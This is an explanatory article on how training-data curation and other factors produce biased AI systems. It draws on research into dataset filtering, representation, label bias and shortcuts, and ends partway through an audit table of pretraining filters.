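# Bias from curated training data, and the other causes of biased AI systems

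## What is curated training data, and when is an AI system biased?

Training data are the examples an AI system learns from. Curation, which engineers also call dataset engineering, turns the available data into a training set by choosing which sources to use, what to remove, and how to weight and label the rest. In the loosest sense, an AI system is biased when it treats groups of people differently or favours some views over others. Curation can cause this bias, but so can what engineers train the system to predict, how they build it and how people use it.

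In outline, engineers train a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, by giving it examples. An image classifier names the object in a photograph. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the recorded one, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. An image classifier learns what a bridegroom looks like from photographs, without a written description, so if they all come from weddings in Ohio, it learns only how bridegrooms look there.

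Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the sum of qᵢ · ℓ(zᵢ; θ), where zᵢ is the i-th example, ℓ is its loss and qᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* to describe several kinds of curation in the same terms. A filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which items stay, gives rejected items a weight of zero and all the others the same weight. Reweighting makes some items count more and others less without adding or removing any. Weighting billions of web pages separately is rarely practical, so engineers usually give all the pages from one source or topic the same weight. Labelling, by contrast, changes the examples themselves.

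### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to continue almost any text by predicting the next token across a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*: the model learns first from prompts paired with good responses, and then from comparisons in which an annotator marks the better of two candidate responses.

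Pretraining needs so much text that people could read only a tiny fraction of it, so curation is automatic and coarse. Post-training datasets are far smaller, so people or other models can judge individual items.

### One web corpus, step by step

Most developers don't release their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released the data and code for its Olmo 3 language models, so outsiders can see how it processed the web pages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2024.

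| Step | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

About one page in eighty survived.

**Sources.** The web supplies 76% of the tokens in the final mix. The rest is mostly academic PDFs (14%) and computer code (7%), with some mathematics and an encyclopedia. The team considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough text to affect a model at that scale. It left small, valuable sources for possible use at a later stage.

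The **language filter** uses a classifier to score each page for English and removes pages that score below 0.65. The card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which the mix was drawn, lists only English. Yet this step removed only about 2.4% of the original pages, or roughly one in nine of those that reached it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a similar English filter by itself on raw Common Crawl and kept just 28.2% of the tokens. Page and token counts are not strictly comparable, but the likeliest explanation for the difference is that earlier rules whose names don't mention language had already removed most pages in other languages. Mohri and colleagues also describe one such rule, which requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with". The order of the filters therefore affects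 which of them appears responsible for a loss.

Repeated crawls and copied pages produce a lot of duplicate text. Exact copies alone made up two thirds of the text that remained after the earlier filtering rules. The team kept only the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies.

**Harmful content.** A blocklist of web addresses removes spam and pornography, which make up a little under 1% of the pages. For the PDFs, the team used a language model to find and remove documents with sensitive personal information, such as bank statements. This removed about 5% of the collection. Other corpora filter more strictly. Xu and colleagues report that C4 rejects any page containing a word from a list of bad words, and that Dolma uses a classifier for toxic text.

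**Quality.** The Olmo 3 team measured a page's quality by its resemblance to a set of positive examples: logs of conversations with ChatGPT, two other collections of material for training assistants, and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They trained a classifier to distinguish these examples from ordinary web text, then used it to score every page. Within each of 24 topics, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The resemblance measured this way can be shallow. Xu and colleagues report that a different quality classifier, FineWeb-Edu's, reversed its classification of about 7% of documents when they were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia.

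To set the proportions of topics and sources, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them, and fitted a formula to predict the scores of untested mixtures. The tests covered question answering, mathematics and code, so the winning mixture has far more science and software in it than the web does. The team tripled the code collection by repeating it and cut the encyclopedia text by a third. Different tests would have produced a different mixture, as the team confirmed by optimising for each of the three abilities separately.

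**Labelling.** People judge individual items mainly during post-training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published accounts, reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons between responses for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta reported dropping comparisons where the two responses were too alike and removing responses with too many emojis or too much apology, though it is unclear whether the second clean-up covered the comparisons. These choices concern manners as much as accuracy. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that managers and clients, rather than annotators, often decide which values the labels should express, and that researchers then call the result "human preferences".

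### Every large training set is curated

Other teams start from the same archive and make different choices. *CuraWeb* (2026), another English corpus, sets its language threshold at 0.5, so it includes a page with a score of 0.6 that Olmo 3's data would have excluded. To train a German model for phones, *From Data to Device* (2026) keeps only the German pages. It rejects a page when the proportion of swear words passes a limit, rather than for a single swear word.

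Mohri and colleagues tested whether one could skip the filtering. They took a random sample of Common Crawl of about 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions, and trained models of increasing size on each version and on the unfiltered sample. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the data, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers extrapolate that training on the whole archive could beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the same rule of thumb, training the larger Olmo 3 model took roughly 10²⁴ operations, a million times fewer.

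This challenges the belief that filters improve a model's general ability. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict English web pages and educational and synthetic text, not how they treat different people. Even an unfiltered crawl is curated, because it contains only what people put online and what the crawler could reach. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a crawler that respects paywalls, passwords and, where appropriate, site owners' requests to stay out. Somebody also has to decide which years to include and how to extract text from a page's code.

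It is more useful to ask which choices the makers of a training set made than whether the set is curated, but for most commercial systems little about those choices is public. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which could cover almost anything. One proposal for filling the gap is a datasheet, a structured document that describes why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should be used for.

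### Three meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three properties of a system, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

A system has *unequal error rates* when it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite commercial face-analysis programs, which do tasks such as guessing a person's gender. These programs did far worse on photographs of dark-skinned women.

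One form of bias is *stereotyped or lopsided association*, in which a system ties a group to certain roles or traits. Many language programs represent words as lists of numbers called word embeddings, which place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings trained on text from one decade reflect the associations of that decade.

An AI system can lean towards some opinions. Suppose a chatbot receives a neutrally worded question about rent control a thousand times and sides with the supporters in 800 of its answers. It leans towards their view, even though it gives landlords and tenants equally fluent replies and uses no stereotypes.

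Measuring an error rate requires a right answer to compare with. The rent-control question may not have one that both sides accept, and an embedding doesn't produce answers. An engineer may therefore equalise a system's error rates without changing its associations or the opinions in its output.

### From a skew to a judgement of unfairness

In each of these cases the skew is a fact about the system, so two people with opposite politics who run the same test should get the same number. Calling the skew unfair adds a claim about how the system should behave, and the number alone can't settle that claim.

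In an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. People who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether 5% of the search results should show women. One person could argue that a search engine should show the world as it is, and another that it shouldn't help to keep the world that way. Google changed its results to show more women.

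No single standard of fairness suits every use. Making decisions independent of sex or ethnicity seems sensible in hiring, where the law may forbid considering them, but would be a mistake in a medical system if they help explain a patient's symptoms. Police may want a risk model that misses few dangerous people, while residents of the neighbourhood it covers may care more about how many harmless people it flags.

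Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, accept that fairness has many meanings but find considerable agreement that equality and non-discrimination form its core. There is less agreement about which characteristics to protect. The European Convention on Human Rights lists language and political opinion, while the UK's Equality Act 2010 lists neither. An English-only corpus is plainly and deliberately skewed, but whether that wrongs anyone depends a good deal on whom the finished system will serve and which list of protected characteristics is applied.

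### Seven sources of harm

In a scenario from Suresh and Guttag, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains, and the model improves. A colleague has a model that rates job applicants and marks women down. He adds more women to his data too, but nothing changes. More data helped the first model because its training data had too few women. It didn't help the second because the labels were prejudiced human ratings, and the added ratings came from the same raters.

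To distinguish such cases, Suresh and Guttag divide a system's life cycle into steps and name seven sources of harm. Their discussion of remedies, which is deliberately not a checklist, gives a fair idea of how much a curator can fix.

| Source | What goes wrong | Can curation of the training data touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data are accurate, and the world they describe is unequal | Partly, by deliberately over- or under-sampling |
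| Representation | The training set has too little data on some of the people the system will serve | Yes, through sources, filters and weights |
| Measurement | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for what matters, or a worse one for some groups | Through better labels; more of the same data won't help |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Hardly; the main remedies change the model or how it represents the data |
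| Learning | The training objective or the design of the model widens a gap | Indirectly, by adding examples of scarce groups |
| Evaluation | The test data don't resemble the users, or an average score hides a weak spot | No; it takes different tests |
| Deployment | People use the system in ways its makers didn't plan for | No |

Representation bias is the kind that curators control most directly. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard set for training image classifiers, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Measurement bias is harder to repair. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Arrest is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity that a system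 learns to predict in place of the one that matters. Collecting more arrest records does not remove this bias.

Other choices come after the data are fixed. Engineers must pick a decision threshold, the score above which a system reports a match or a positive answer. A judge may set the length of a sentence using a score designed for decisions about pretrial release.

The sources of bias also overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. When engineers shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware, it tends to keep what it learned about common features at the expense of rare ones. The smaller model can then be less accurate than the original for a group that was scarce in the data. Either more examples of that group or keeping the model at its original size might have prevented the loss.

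## How does a skewed selection of data become skewed behaviour?

A skewed selection of training data can change a model's behaviour in three ways. The first is scarcity, where a model has few examples of a group and so learns that group less well. The second is association, where the selection changes which things occur together, such as women and a particular job, and the model learns the new pattern. The third is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer inside the selection but not outside it, such as a ruler in photographs of skin cancer. Collecting more data in the same way can fix scarcity but not false associations or shortcuts, because the new data contain them too.

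### How a filter makes a group scarce

A group's keep rate is the fraction of its items that survives a filter. If group g starts with share s_g of the data and has keep rate k_g, its share after filtering is

s′_g = s_g · k_g / Σ_h (s_h · k_h)

In words, multiply the old share by the keep rate, then divide by the sum of that product over all groups.

Suppose 80% of 100,000 items are about group A and 20% are about group B, and a filter keeps 90% of the items about A and 60% of those about B. That leaves 72,000 items about A and 12,000 about B, so B's share falls from 20% to 14.3%.

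Only the ratio between the keep rates affects the shares. A harsher filter that kept 9% of A and 6% of B would also leave B with 14.3% of the data, but with 1,200 items instead of 12,000. The ratios multiply when engineers apply several filters in a row. In the example, the first filter takes the data from one item about B for every four about A to one for every six. A second filter with the same keep rates would make it one for every nine, or 10% of the data, and a third would bring B below 7%.

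Suppose a model's error rate on each group is 0.05 + 3/√n, where n is the number of training items about that group. The 0.05 remains however much data is added, and the 3/√n term halves each time n quadruples.

| | Items about A | Items about B | Error on A | Error on B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 80,000 | 20,000 | 6.06% | 7.12% | 1.06 |
| After the filter | 72,000 | 12,000 | 6.12% | 7.74% | 1.62 |
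| Same total, with equal keep rates | 67,200 | 16,800 | 6.16% | 7.31% | 1.16 |

The gap grows from about 1.1 to 1.6 points. Most of the growth comes from the unequal keep rates, since a filter that removed the same number of items evenly would have widened the gap by only a tenth of a point.

This calculation is unfavourable to filters because it assumes that the items they keep are no better than the ones they reject. If cleaning the data lowered the 3 in the formula to 2.3, B's error would return to about 7.1%, its level before the filter, and A's would fall to 5.9%. Neither error would be higher than before the filter, but the gap between them would still be wider.

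If B's floor rises from 0.05 to 0.07 and A's stays the same, the gap after filtering is 3.6 points. A hundred times as much data about both groups would reduce the gap to 2.2 points, and unlimited data would reduce it only to 2. Cutting the data about A from 72,000 items to about 4,000 would close the gap by raising the error on A to 9.7%, the same as the error on B, but this wouldn't help anyone in group B.

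### Noise, bias and variance

To explain what is in the floor and why one group's might be higher, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the gap between two groups into three parts in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* One part is called "bias" in a statistical sense unrelated to prejudice or unfairness, so a model can have none of it and still treat one group much worse than another.

We could train the same kind of model many times to predict people's salaries from their age and education, using a fresh sample of the same size each time.

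- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction would make. Two people of the same age and education can earn different salaries, and nothing in the records explains why.
- *Bias* is the distance between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of all these models. If salaries rise and then fall with age, a model that can only draw straight lines will be wrong in the same way every time.
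- *Variance* measures how far the individual models scatter around their average. Each happened to see different people.

Writing N, B and V for the three parts, and 0 and 1 for the groups, the expected gap is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance reduces error wherever the average model is wrong, because a model that disagrees with it is right.

More data mainly shrinks variance. It can also shrink statistical bias if the model is flexible enough, but otherwise the engineers need a different kind of model. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about each person. In the worked example, the floor is therefore noise plus any bias that remains with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the same general shape to real errors to estimate how much a gap would shrink with more data. They warn that the floor is hard to estimate because the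 shrinking part of the curve dominates at practical sample sizes.

They also proved that when noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it gets more information or makes some predictions worse than they need to be. Discarding A's data does the latter. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that if two groups have equal error, the overall error can't be lower than the best achievable error for the harder group. In the worked example, that means an error of at least 7% for both groups, although A's could have been 5%.

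Than's second theorem is that, even when the data are perfectly clean and a flawless rule exists, every learning method has cases where the expected ratio of the two groups' errors is at least 1/4. Equal errors give a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out equality, although Than reads it as proof that finite data alone make disparity unavoidable. A simpler argument, from variance, is more convincing. A small group supplies fewer examples, so a model's errors on that group depend more on which examples the model happened to get.

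### Three case studies

Chen and colleagues applied their method to three prediction tasks, and scarcity turned out to matter to very different degrees.

In a study of book reviews, a model predicted a reader's rating, from one to five, from the text of the review. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The model's mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated error floors were almost identical (0.0013 and 0.0011), which suggested that noise wasn't responsible for the gap. The researchers then held the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men. The shortage of reviews of books by women therefore seems to explain the whole gap.

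One model used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. It also wrongly predicted that 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women earned more than $50,000 (false positives). Which sex has the higher error rate therefore depends on the kind of error. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between the sexes in missed high earners by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 in false positives.

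One estimate of the noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so much of the remaining difference may be impossible to remove without new information. The problem was worst among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest splitting that job category into narrower ones.

**Deaths in intensive care.** The third model used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 patients to predict which would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%, so scarcity can't be the only cause of the differences in error. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers estimated that more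 patients' notes wouldn't help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

Training on equal numbers of examples from each group would not guarantee equal errors either. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one model, the same mistake in its parameters can worsen predictions more for one group than for the other, because the groups' characteristics are distributed differently.

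### What happens when researchers change a group's share

The case studies mostly used existing data without changing its makeup, but Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) deliberately varied the proportion of women in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They gave the two sexes equal numbers of cases of each disease, so that a difference in how often men and women were ill could not explain the result. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

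The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with an equal mix. Models trained on an equal mix did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone. A second X-ray collection and two other network designs showed the same tendency. However, AUC depends only on how a model ranks images, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports many X-ray models with no significant sex difference in AUC but different false alarm rates for men and women.

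Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned the question into one of design: given a fixed number of training items, how many should come from each group? They call the answer an allocation. They assumed that the error on group g follows

σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g counts items from the group and n counts all items. The first term is what the model can learn only from the group itself, the second is what it can learn from anybody, and δ_g is the floor. To minimise the average error over the whole population, group g's share of the training set should be proportional to (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population.

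In the worked example, with equal floors, p is one half and σ is the same for both groups. The formula gives B about 28% of the training set, more than its 20% of the population, because training data has diminishing returns. The training set has fewer items about B, so an extra one lowers the error on B more than an extra item about A lowers the error on A. With 84,000 items in total, moving B from 14.3% to 28% would lower the error on B from 7.7% to 6.9%. The average error over everyone would fall only from 6.44% to 6.37%, so a curator who watched only the average would hardly notice.

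Rolf and colleagues found much the same in five real datasets. Average error stayed fairly flat across a wide middle range of ways to divide the training data between groups, though the errors on individual groups could vary considerably. The most harm came when a group's share of the data was very small. In a skin-lesion dataset, for example, average error rose sharply once images of patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set.

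The five datasets differed in how much one group's data helped another. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, performance on each group depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, and the fitted exponents (0.47 and 0.54) were close to the one half assumed above. For book ratings, course certificates and incomes, the total amount of data mattered more. Reweighting the scarce group often helped when its share was tiny, but it helped less than a better allocation did, and it made the book-rating model worse. Counting each of B's 12,000 items one and a half times restores B's 20% share of the total weight but doesn't replace the 8,000 lost items.

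The formula is a poor guide to exact numbers. One experiment used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose how much of each genre to include in a new set of 40,000, so as to minimise error on the worse-off group. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### Later experiments found that scarcity often matters less

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) returned to chest X-rays in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients had more than a hundred images in the NIH collection, so the team used one per patient, preferring images with a disease label. The proportion of women in the training data still affected the results for some diseases, but it didn't fully explain the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models trained and tested on the NIH images did better on men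 even when every training image showed a woman. Models trained and tested on the other collection, CheXpert, did better on women.

One popular explanation was that breast tissue obscures the lungs. The team cropped the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on, so at least some of the difference seems to come from the test images or their labels. The team found signs of frequent labelling errors, particularly in the NIH collection.

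*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) challenges the usual view that underrepresentation in training data makes a model biased. The researchers removed a disadvantaged group from the training data in stages, until none of it was left, but kept it in the test data. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the fraction of real positives that a model finds. Removing the group completely increased the gap significantly in only two of eight combinations of dataset and group. In the NIH X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06. In the census data, it rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for women, but it was only 0.09 when a fifth of the women's records remained. When the researchers removed unmarried and divorced people, the gap shrank.

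Six of these eight tests used logistic regression on tables of facts about people or places. Such a simple model has little variance, so it probably needs few examples of each group and can be fitted mostly with data from the other groups. The result is a good reason to doubt that scarcity is always the main problem, but a weaker reason to ignore scarcity in image models.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when a group's share of the training data will matter. They continued training models that had already trained on a random sample, using sets of equal size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. In chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether they made up all of the extra training data or none of it. In skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if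 it had trained on none of them. The slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14. It wasn't reliably steeper for groups that had been scarce in the earlier training or on which the model had done badly.

A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. If those lists are similar for men and women with the same diagnosis, what the model learns from men carries over to women. The researchers showed this with a model that sorted coloured handwritten digits into odd and even. It handled a colour missing from the later training, but did badly on digits above five if trained only on the smaller ones.

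They also proved a limit on how much retraining a model's last layer on a different mix of data can change its accuracy on either of two groups. The change is at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε is the total variation distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, among items with the same label. This distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In two large X-ray models, balancing the extra data by the type of image or procedure raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did very little.

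This contradicts the findings of Larrazabal's team less than it may seem to. The models Alloula and colleagues studied had usually been trained on data from both groups before the researchers changed the proportions. When Alloula's team trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times larger.

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) found that skewed data can affect performance differently for sex and age, even within one task. The researchers built seven training sets with different proportions of men and women and three with different age profiles, all with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. Models trained on mostly male data did better on men, but when women made up 95% of the training data, the basic model did about equally well on both sexes. Performance across age groups hardly followed the training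 data. Models did best on the youngest patients even when people aged 50 or under supplied only 5% of the images. The researchers ran each condition five times and did no significance tests, so small differences are weak evidence.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the worst results for patients under 40 in three chest X-ray collections, where they made up 19.1%, 31.8% and 6.3% of the data. It attributes this to their small numbers, but nobody varied those numbers to test the explanation, and the skin-lesion results show how misleading such a comparison can be. The safest conclusion from all these experiments is that the near-total absence of a group is dangerous, especially in image models trained from scratch. Within a range of roughly 30% to 50%, a group's share of the data often does little to predict how well the model will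 work for that group.

### Association: the filter changes what goes with what

The worked example treated all of B's items as alike. Suppose instead that the 20,000 items are photographs of women in hospitals, 8,000 of doctors and 12,000 of nurses. The filter keeps 30% of the doctors and 80% of the nurses, which leaves 2,400 doctors and 9,600 nurses, 12,000 in all. Doctors have fallen from 40% of the women to 20%, but a check of group shares would not show this, because B's keep rate is still 60% and its share of the whole is still 14.3%.

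If group A consists of photographs of men, of whom 40% are also doctors, and the filter treats male doctors and nurses alike, then the filter creates a considerable correlation between sex and occupation where there was none. The usual loss for such a task is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training set. When nothing in a photograph but the person's sex hints at the job, the model will therefore learn to give "doctor" a probability of 40% for a man and 20% for a woman. (Some models exaggerate the skew further, which is called bias amplification.) Training on ten times as many photographs, filtered in the same way, would only bring the model's estimate for women closer to the incorrect 20%.

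This also shows the limits of splitting error into noise, bias and variance. The split compares a model with the best possible prediction for the population that the training data came from. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave aside problems with where the data came from and prejudice in the labels. If the filter or the labels have changed the pattern, a model can score perfectly on this measure and still be wrong about the world.

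Ceccon and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage. Besides removing a group, they relabelled some of its positive training examples as negative. In the NIH X-rays, this meant recording sick women as healthy. Relabelling a fifth of them raised the gap in true positive rate between men and women from 0.01 to 0.09, more than removing women altogether had. Relabelling all of them raised it to 0.48. In the census data, relabelling the same proportions raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 and then to 0.55.

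A model can apply a different pattern to women only if its inputs indicate who is a woman. Engineers often delete the column that records a person's sex, but other features can reveal it. A separate model predicted sex from the X-rays almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). False labels did the most damage in datasets with strong clues to a person's group. In the two datasets with the weakest clues to ethnicity, even relabelling every positive example made no significant difference to the gap.

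Relabelling is harsher than filtering, because it leaves false examples in the data, while a filter that drops sick women leaves only true ones. A filter working in the same way would therefore probably have a smaller effect than these numbers show. The results also suggest that adding more of a scarce group can widen the gap if the labels are bad. With a fifth of the positives relabelled, leaving the group out completely gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tests, though in five of those six the difference was within the variation between runs.

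### Shortcuts: the right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 photographs of malignant skin lesions from its surgeons, who put a ruler in 80% of them, and 1,000 photographs of benign lesions from a screening clinic, where 5% include a ruler. Of the 850 photographs with a ruler, 800 show cancer. A model that relied only on rulers would classify 87.5% of all the photographs correctly. Rulers are much easier to recognise than melanomas, and the loss for a given prediction is the same whether the model based it on the lesion or the ruler.

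If the hospital then used the model in a clinic that never uses rulers, a model that relied on rulers alone would miss every cancer. If that clinic's patients were mostly women, the model would miss more cancers in women than in men, even if women made up half of both training collections. A shortcut can thus produce a gap between groups even when the training data is balanced between them. Raumanns and colleagues list surgical markers, medical instruments and differences between cameras or scanners as known causes of this problem, and note that balancing one demographic characteristic may not remove them.

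Rolf and colleagues found a likely case in the skin-lesion data. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every one of them was benign. Any feature found only in SONIC's photographs would therefore predict "benign" within the collection, even if it had nothing to do with skin. When the team left SONIC out of the training data, a model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though this removed more than 40% of the training images. The team didn't check which features the model used, and the lower proportion of benign images may also explain some of the improvement.

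Random test images from the same collection can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too. The review *Machine learning for medical imaging* describes the usual test: train on data from one source, test on data from another and look for a drop in performance. But a drop can have other causes. Raumanns and colleagues tested their models on smartphone photographs from Brazil as well as images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Both overall performance and the gaps between groups changed. That could mean the models had relied on shortcuts, or only that lesions look different in phone photographs.

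## Which curation steps remove some groups more than others?

Most filters measure words, style, topic or the match between a picture and its caption. These vary between groups, so a filter can remove more of one group's material without using any information about who wrote a page or whom it describes. Word blocklists removed African American English from one major corpus at several times the rate of other English. Toxicity classifiers remove so little ordinary web text that they can hardly change a large group's share of the data. Classifiers that score quality, or how well a caption fits its picture, remove far more and can change the shares considerably, though the group that loses share is not always the expected one.

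### Word blocklists

A blocklist rejects any page that contains even one listed word, however the word is used. The best-studied list was used to filter C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The list contains slurs and words such as "porn" and "sex", and was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. If a dataset had 100 White-aligned pages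 for each African American English page, a filter with these removal rates would raise that to about 162.

Many of the rejected pages were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% were on largely sexual topics, and the rest covered subjects including medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. But when the researchers read 50 rejected pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found that only 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were harmless, so most of these pages were the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

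The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same program to C4 and counted 447,032 pages of African American English without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics then read a sample. They recognised the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the program gave a 50–60% probability of being African American English, but in only 23% of those it put above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 42% figure partly reflects the removal of pages about hip hop, whoever wrote them. The filtering still seems to have reduced the dialect itself, because a separate program that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found every one of them less often afterwards.

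### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, then gives each new text a score. Unlike a blocklist, it can use the surrounding words, so it may not flag a medical page that names a body part. But it also learns the labellers' attitudes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the scores of Perspective API, a popular classifier, match the attitudes of conservative white women, who tended to rate African American dialect as more toxic.

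Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how much ordinary web text such filters remove. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl, found the names of people, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 of these mentions. Each of the three toxicity classifiers they tried flagged less than 1% of any group's mentions, but two of them flagged mentions of women roughly three to four times as often as mentions of men.

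The classifiers also disagreed about what was toxic. One flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. Among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered sample, so some of the gap between the sexes is what the engineers wanted.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. This evidence is limited because an average score doesn't show how many texts fall below a particular threshold. The team also chose texts that the dialect program classified with at least 80% confidence, and native speakers' readings of C4 suggest that most pages it labels as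 African American English with that confidence aren't in the dialect.

### An audit of four pretraining filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared the decisions of filters with those of people. They started from 102,727 English pages from the August 2024 crawl and picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They ran four filters on them: the C4 blocklist, a list of slurs called Hatebase, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier that had learned from Reddit forums banned for abuse. Some of their results, as percentages of sentences flagged, were:

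| Sentences that mention | C4 blocklist | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender (not transgender) people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
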